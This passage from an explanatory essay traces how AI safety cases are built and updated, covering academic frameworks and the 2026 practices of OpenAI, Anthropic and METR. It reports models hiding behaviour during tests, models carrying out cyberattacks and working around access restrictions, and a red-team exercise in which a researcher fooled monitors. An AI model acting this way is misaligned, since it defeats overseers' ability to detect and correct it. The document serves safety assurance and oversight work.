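It is equally hard to specify who the users will be. In Buhl and colleagues' sample case, anyone with a free online account can use the model. The researchers consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario individually, and suggest that developers may have to write safety cases for specific applications instead of general release. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy and retrain the model, and the release cannot be undone.

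Researchers also have no agreed list of hazards. Clymer and colleagues accept that a red team, a group that looks for ways to cause harm with a system, will miss some. They ask only that the red team be about as good at finding them as the people who might misuse the model. AISI's programme lists several basic disagreements, including whether highly capable models will try to subvert their safety measures. Engineers assessing an aircraft may disagree about how often a runway's markings disappear, but they don't have to consider whether the aircraft will try to subvert its safety measures.

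Failure rates are another gap. Buhl and colleagues' sample case includes the objective of keeping the probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below 10⁻⁷ a year. Showing this from experience alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. Goemans and colleagues avoid a numerical limit because they think it would suggest more rigour than anyone could achieve. That is fair, but nobody can calculate a risk ratio like Denney and Pai's without a baseline probability.

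Some of these difficulties differ only in degree from those of self-driving cars, which also meet situations that nobody listed. One advantage of a model that runs only on its developer's servers, compared with a fleet of cars, is that the developer can observe its use in one place and, if necessary, switch it off for everyone.

### The BIG Argument

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, approach the problem from safety engineering. The paper is a direct link to the 2015 proposal, because Ibrahim Habli co-wrote both. John McDermid, who had worked with Kelly on repairing safety cases after a change, is also an author. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The authors thought that research on frontier AI had concentrated on what a model can do and paid too little attention to where people use it. They divide the argument into four parts:

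- **Ethics.** The benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed. No group should bear only the risks.
- **The system.** The wider system that contains the AI model is safe enough, both in its intended conditions and outside them.
- **A purpose-specific model.** A model trained for one task meets the safety requirements that engineers derived from the system's hazards.
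- **A general-purpose model.** The model's capabilities don't lead to unacceptable outcomes, either because they are too weak or because safeguards reduce the risk.

The ethics argument depends on the system argument, which depends on one or both of the model arguments. Developers can connect the two model arguments when they build a specialised model on top of a general one.

The paper's example of a purpose-specific model is one that recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden change in the dose of one drug can be dangerous. The original model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for the clinicians who had treated the same patients. The researchers changed the model's inputs and penalised large dose changes during training, which reduced the model's figure to 8%. The safety case can therefore trace a training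 decision back to a danger to patients.

Good recommendations alone would not make the hospital's system safe. In another example, the rules require nurses to have a written prescription before giving a drug by infusion, but in an emergency a doctor may approve the infusion verbally and write the prescription later. Software that insisted on an electronic prescription first could delay urgent treatment, and testing the model alone would not reveal this problem.

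For general-purpose models, Habli and colleagues adapt Clymer and colleagues' four kinds of argument and redraw them in GSN. They accept that some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are worrying in any setting. In their view, developers should show with high confidence that a model doesn't have these capabilities, and assess the risk of harm once they know how people will use it. This split seems sensible, though a company that releases a model to everyone may never have a well-defined setting to assess.

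Habli and colleagues call a safety case "a living, dynamic approach", citing the 2015 paper. They recommend monitoring and updates to keep the argument valid as the system and its context change. Their separation of the model argument from the system argument could help with this. If a hospital's supplier replaced the general-purpose model behind an assistant, engineers would start with the model argument and check which system claims relied on it. If the hospital gave the same assistant to less experienced staff, the engineers would start with the system argument.

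But the paper is mostly about the structure of the argument. It doesn't specify monitors, thresholds or update rules for a general-purpose model, and it calls for case studies on actual AI systems.

### An illustration: help with cyberattacks

The example below applies Habli's four steps of identifying, monitoring, analysing and responding to the claim that a model gives no significant help with cyberattacks. It uses parts of Goemans and colleagues' template, but the model, the numbers and the update rules are invented.

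Goemans and colleagues start with the least sophisticated attacks that could cause serious harm, reasoning that a model unable to help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. One of their subclaims is that the model can't raise a technically minded non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in finding and exploiting software flaws. The evidence comes from "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player must break into a system and find a hidden string of characters.

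Suppose apprentices solve 40 of 100 exercises. At release, the model solves 22 with the best tools its developer could build. The developer concludes that the model is well below apprentice level and sets a trigger at 30. In doing so, it assumes that users won't have much better tools than the testers had.

**Identify.** That assumption is the most obvious assurance deficit, and its assurance variable is the model's score with the best publicly available tools. A second deficit is that automated tests don't measure whether a person and a model working together may do better than either alone. Its variable is the score of non-experts who use the model. A third deficit is that the exercises may not represent real attacks. For this, the developer can track how often investigators find that an attacker used the model.

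**Monitor.** The developer follows public rankings of AI agents to find better tools. It repeats the automated test every month, but the study with human volunteers only once a year because such studies are expensive. It also exchanges information with security organisations about real attacks. The developer uses test scores as leading indicators and confirmed attacks as a lagging indicator.

**Analyse.** Three months after the model's release, a free tool appears that lets it run its own code and correct its mistakes. With this tool, the model solves 34 of 100 exercises, which is above the trigger but below apprentice level. With so few exercises, the model's true level could be anywhere from 25% to 43%, so the developer can't yet rule out that it has reached 40%.

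As at the runway intersection, the cross belongs on the failed assumption, here the one about tools, and not on the original test result.

The developer wrote two rules before release. If the score reaches 30, software crosses out the assumption, marks the claims that depend on it as unsupported and gives the safety team an urgent task. The developer also stops the model from running code for new accounts until the team finishes that task. If the score reaches 40, the developer suspends the model and the team must withdraw the claim.

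The first rule applies. The team runs 400 exercises with the new tool, and the model solves 136 of them, again 34%. The range is now about 29% to 39%, just below apprentice level. A separate review team agrees to restore the claim with the new tool included in the assumption, and senior managers lift the restriction.

However, the margin has shrunk from 18 points to 6. Another tool that helped as much would take the model past apprentice level, and rewording the claim could not then make it true. The company would have to argue instead that the model can help with attacks but safeguards prevent people from using it that way. That argument needs different evidence, so the team should start work on it now. Buhl and colleagues expected inability arguments in general to fail in this way as models improved.

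New kinds of attack are harder to deal with because nobody can write a test for them in advance. For these attacks, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring, backed by a protocol for revising the safety case and another for taking the model offline quickly. They say this could fail because the harm may happen faster than anyone can notice and respond, or because a company has strong commercial reasons not to shut down its own product.

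The same pressure could affect the monthly test. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly on, and a team that got a score of 34 might decide that the new tool was unrealistic and leave it out. An outside reviewer could check that decision. If the company had published the weights, the monthly tests would still reveal the change, but neither rule could affect the copies already on other people's computers.

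## 2026: Recurring risk reports and the through-life criticism

In March 2026, Feakins and two colleagues at the University of York criticised how AI safety researchers were using safety cases, arguing that most of those for frontier AI justify releasing a model that is already built and neglect evidence from the rest of its life. One of the three, Ibrahim Habli, had co-written the 2015 proposal for dynamic safety cases. Some companies began to look beyond release decisions that year. Anthropic started to reissue its risk assessment every few months, and OpenAI proposed safety documents for training runs.

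### Borrowing the name and the methods

AI researchers had justified their interest in safety cases partly by pointing to industries that already used them, such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues accept this reasoning only if researchers adopt the methods as well as the name. Otherwise, they argue, the history of safety cases in nuclear power is no reason to trust one for AI, and researchers should call their documents something else.

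Most of all, they want AI safety cases to include through-life assurance. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made while developing it. Tests, such as checking the effects of a bird strike, are only one step in the argument. In their view, AI developers more often argue in a safety case that a model is safe to release because they looked for problems and didn't find any. They would also want to know whether the developer changed the training data to limit what the model knows about biological weapons, and whether, before the developer built a new type of model, managers considered if its reasoning would be harder to read.

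Some of their smaller objections are weaker. For example, they object that Goemans and colleagues support a claim directly with evidence, without an argument in between. GSN allows this, and the simulated taxi runs supported a claim about the self-taxiing aircraft in the same way. Omitting the argument is a problem mainly when the claim is much broader than the evidence.

They also object to Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that regulators review "risk cases" alongside safety cases, because the UK Ministry of Defence had considered risk cases and rejected them. But the "Risk Case" in the Nimrod Review was meant to replace the safety case, whereas Clymer and colleagues mean a separate document arguing that a system is too dangerous. The ministry's decision therefore has little bearing on the suggestion.

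### How far the criticism holds

The criticism is mostly fair about emphasis, as two papers cover development better in their definitions than in their examples. Clymer and colleagues begin with decisions about whether to train and deploy AI systems, then focus on deployment, though they say developers could adapt the framework to decisions about continuing to train. Buhl and colleagues define development to include design, training, fine-tuning and safeguards, and want developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, but their sample safety case is for a model that is ready for release.

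Company policies were somewhat broader. An early version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three companies typically planned to test models during training, before deployment and after deployment. The proposals for revoking certificates and updating safety cases also applied after deployment. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge some of this work but consider it underdeveloped.

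Feakins and colleagues are more critical of Hilton and colleagues, who suggested a separate safety case for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. They think this splits up decisions that belong together. But safety engineers have long divided safety cases into connected modules, so a separate case for pretraining does not in itself depart from their practice. The danger is that nobody records how the modules connect. For example, a developer might remove virology papers from the training data and later let the released model search the web. Each module could look sound even though web search had undone the effect of removing the papers.

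Feakins and colleagues also disagree with Hilton and colleagues about organisational culture. They read Hilton and colleagues as saying that culture matters only for less capable systems, and argue that a more capable model probably needs a safer organisation around it. A safety management system could supply evidence of how safe the organisation is.

It is harder to know how much evidence from development can show. An engineer can calculate how a thicker part will change an engine, but nobody can predict the effects of most training decisions that precisely. In an example from Feakins and colleagues, a developer can't remove all information about weapons from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and then to reason about its safety rules before answering. Someone with authority accepts the remaining risk and any side effects, such as a tendency to flatter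 users. The record shows why the developer chose these safeguards, but the developer still has to test the finished model to learn whether they worked.

The British ALARP principle also fits some AI risks poorly. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, but the test compares the cost of a safeguard with the harm it would prevent, and no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. A company would still need a finite estimate of the harm or a separate limit on its probability, like the 0.1% in Clymer and colleagues' example.

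### Do safety cases harm reasoning?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. For example, a team told to show that a model is safe might look for favourable results and find reasons to discount the others.

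The York researchers reply that a safety case is supposed to bring together evidence about risk throughout development. In their view, Greenblatt's criticism applies to the safety cases AI researchers have been writing, and repeats an old debate among safety engineers about paper safety. Their reply is a good answer to the idea that developers must choose between evidence and a safety case, but a weaker one to the worry about bias. The people responsible for the Nimrod's safety case assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway", despite their industry's long experience of the method.

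A developer can reduce the bias by assigning someone to argue the other side. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy ask what could defeat each claim, and Clymer and colleagues' risk cases would have a similar purpose. That purpose is a good reason to keep risk cases, despite the York researchers' objection.

Feakins and colleagues do show that misunderstandings about safety cases have spread. They cite Bowen and colleagues, who wrote that under the Ministry of Defence's 1997 standards a developer needs only one compelling safety case, after which "testing can stop". In fact, the ministry's 1997 software standard also covered later changes and incidents.

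### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applied the company's risk process to models it had released and, in some cases, to models it used internally. That summer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and software rewards good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. The pause followed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early signs that OpenAI's next model might have critical hacking abilities.

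On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

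Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure:

1. The training team documents how it has reduced the risk of the model learning bad behaviour, for example by checking its data and repairing tasks that reward cheating.
2. A member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond.
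3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, staff must immediately activate a plan to pause all the affected runs.

The guidelines also rely on isolating, monitoring and, where necessary, stopping models during training.

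This answers much of the York criticism. The repaired tasks and checked data are evidence of decisions made during development, and the team must present them before it knows how the finished model will perform. The dissenting report also addresses the concern about biased reasoning. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock-market listings, so stopping a major run could be expensive. OpenAI would make the senior leader of each run responsible for its safety case and count safety in performance reviews, which should help. It would also open the cases to internal oversight bodies and auditors.

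According to Bu, OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice and expected to revise them over the following weeks. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which arranges its safeguards by stage: research, internal deployment and external deployment, followed by incident response. Feakins and colleagues use a similar through-life structure in their sample argument, dividing the controls on each hazard into development, deployment and post-deployment. But a safety argument has to show that the safeguards are sufficient, and arranging them by stage doesn't do that.

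### Anthropic's recurring reports

Anthropic piloted its risk reports in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low, though not fully negligible, risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic intended the conclusion to also cover future models within a stated scope. This scope limited the argument's use, like the buffers that Buhl and colleagues proposed.

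Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first under the third version of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic expected to publish a new one every three to six months. The report covers all of the company's activities, including models that only its staff use, whereas a safety case usually covers one system. It rates four kinds of catastrophic risk: sabotage by AI models, automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and new chemical and biological weapons.

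The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes changes to the policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated research and novel weapons, and new rules on coverage dates. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives the coverage date as 15 July, about a month before publication. Anthropic's report also covers "Model 2", a more capable model that the company was using heavily but didn't plan to release.

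Anthropic's argument about misalignment has eight claims. Misalignment here means that something in a model's processing is unethical, illegal or otherwise clearly objectionable and could influence what the model does. The total risk is the sum of three parts: misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that appears in many situations ("pervasive"), and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations ("context-dependent"). For each part,

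risk = *p* × *h* × *u*

where *p* is the probability that the misalignment occurs, *h* is the expected harm if it does, and *u* is the share of that harm that Anthropic's safeguards fail to prevent. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* matches the claims to the terms.

| Misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share of harm not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (claim 2) | Low (claim 5) |
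| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (claim 3) | No estimate | Somewhat low (claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low for probability and harm combined (claim 4) | See left | Low (claim 5) |

Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the tests and monitoring that Anthropic relies on. Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered enough ways a catastrophe could happen, and claim 8 is that deliberately engineered misalignment poses a low risk. Part of claim 3 concerns how these particular models were trained, so the argument includes some of the development evidence that Feakins and colleagues ask for.

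The formula is sound, but its terms can depend on each other. Mowshowitz objects to claim 6 because pervasive, unknown misalignment would already have escaped detection, so the safeguards would probably miss it too. If Anthropic expected to prevent 70% of the resulting harm but prevented only 10%, *u* would be 90% instead of 30%, and this part of the risk would be three times as high. Claim 1 affects even more of the argument because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert capabilities.

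Mowshowitz also rejects claim 7. Anthropic describes eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself out of the company's control, and argues that each is unlikely. He replies that dealing with eight dangers the company anticipated is weak evidence about unexpected ones. Rushby's list of assumptions had the same problem, because nobody could show that it was complete.

### From "very low" to "low"

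In February, Anthropic rated the sabotage risk "very low but not negligible". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents, in which three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Mowshowitz also gives the new rating as "low", but he writes that the claims support "very low" and that Anthropic chose the higher rating out of caution because its uncertainty had increased. Both explanations could be right if the incidents caused some of that uncertainty.

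The two ratings cover slightly different risks. In February, "sabotage" included inadvertent harm, such as from innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. In August, Anthropic renamed the category "misalignment in high-stakes settings", and Mowshowitz says that it excluded honest mistakes. A higher rating for a narrower category suggests that the overall concern had grown by more than the change from "very low" to "low" indicates. Denney and Pai avoid this problem by keeping their definitions and baseline fixed, which also lets them calculate a ratio, something that isn't possible with verbal ratings.

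The ratings for automated research are also hard to compare. Anthropic's February table rates this risk "very low", but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, says it "stays at 'low'". Anthropic may have changed the rating between editions, or the blog may be mistaken. Either way, Anthropic had become less sure of its assessment. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A model that already gets nearly every question right can improve a great deal without its score changing much.

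Anthropic also downgraded its February verdict on familiar chemical and biological weapons. It did so because, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters had been missing from contractors' conversations with the models for eleven months. The February argument was already wrong when Anthropic published it, like the Nimrod's safety case, so the snapshot assumption did not cause the error. But Anthropic corrected the mistake in the next edition, about six months later, which is an advantage of reissuing an argument on a schedule.

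### Outside reviews

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments. In March 2026, its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* gave feedback on the evidence and reasoning in a separate report about one model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR was more critical in May, when it concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February report doesn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought had little value as evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

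METR wrote two versions of this review, the second taking account of changes that Anthropic was expected to make. METR (2026) said it expected the public report to change accordingly and would review it again if other changes affected its opinion. Review and revision can therefore happen between scheduled editions.

METR also tested some of the evidence directly. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the role of a misbehaving AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. This conclusion depends on the assumption that models have to plan where monitors can see, which is close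 to Anthropic's claim 1.

METR's review of the August report was more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions. METR expected different terms for future reviews. Unlike the UK's offshore regulator, METR had no power to withhold approval.

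### Company practice and the 2015 lifecycle

Both companies do some version of each of Habli's four steps, though people carry out most of the work at intervals.

| Step | Anthropic's risk reports | OpenAI's training guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Staff list the argument's limitations | A colleague writes a dissenting report |
| Monitor | Staff and software look for bad behaviour between editions | Software raises alerts during training |
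| Analyse | Staff reassess the claims every three to six months | Staff answer alerts, and senior leaders review the case |
| Respond | Staff publish revised claims and ratings | Software pauses a run if nobody answers a priority alert in time; staff activate a plan to pause runs if a finding could invalidate the case |

Anthropic's risk report on its Claude Mythos Preview model also comes close to the first step. Its table of contents lists a section on observations that could change the assessment. These observations could become assurance variables if engineers gave each one a measurement and a threshold.

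OpenAI's rule about unanswered alerts is automatic, but it isn't an update rule in Habli's sense, because it depends on whether somebody has acknowledged the alert. If an engineer had acknowledged an alert that proved a safety claim false, the rule would not by itself stop the run. The rule about new findings is closer, because its condition is whether a finding could invalidate the safety argument. But people have to make that judgement, and the rule then requires them to pause training. Bu describes no rule for changing the argument afterwards.

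OpenAI's November account links a condition to a response more directly. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that OpenAI trains models without internet access and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This resembles Rushby's runtime monitors, but the published description has no step in which the software marks a claim as unsupported.

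Google DeepMind's policy also relied on people to respond. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, governance bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council would review and approve the response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. The policy's wording leaves the council to decide what the response should be.

Anthropic has at least one threshold that is measurable in principle. According to SiliconANGLE, the company thinks self-improving AI systems may start to become a problem when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI began to speed it up. Staff judged in August that this had not happened. The eight claims about misalignment use words such as "unlikely" and "low", which make it harder to say in advance what result would refute them.

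New evidence can therefore go unaddressed until the next report. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes models exploiting a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around access restrictions. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact. They are still relevant to claim 2, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and may well be consistent with it. If Anthropic took the full six months to publish its next report, the August argument would by then describe a situation seven months old.

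A live link would have been most useful for detecting the missing weapons filters. Anthropic could have counted the conversations that bypassed the filters and linked the count to its claim about safeguards, with a threshold of zero for any traffic it had assumed was filtered. The 133 million exchanges over eleven months average about 400,000 a day, so the count would probably have passed the threshold on the first day. Software could then have marked the claim as unsupported and alerted the safety team. But the count would have had to include contractors' conversations, and a team that believed these were already filtered might not have thought to check them.
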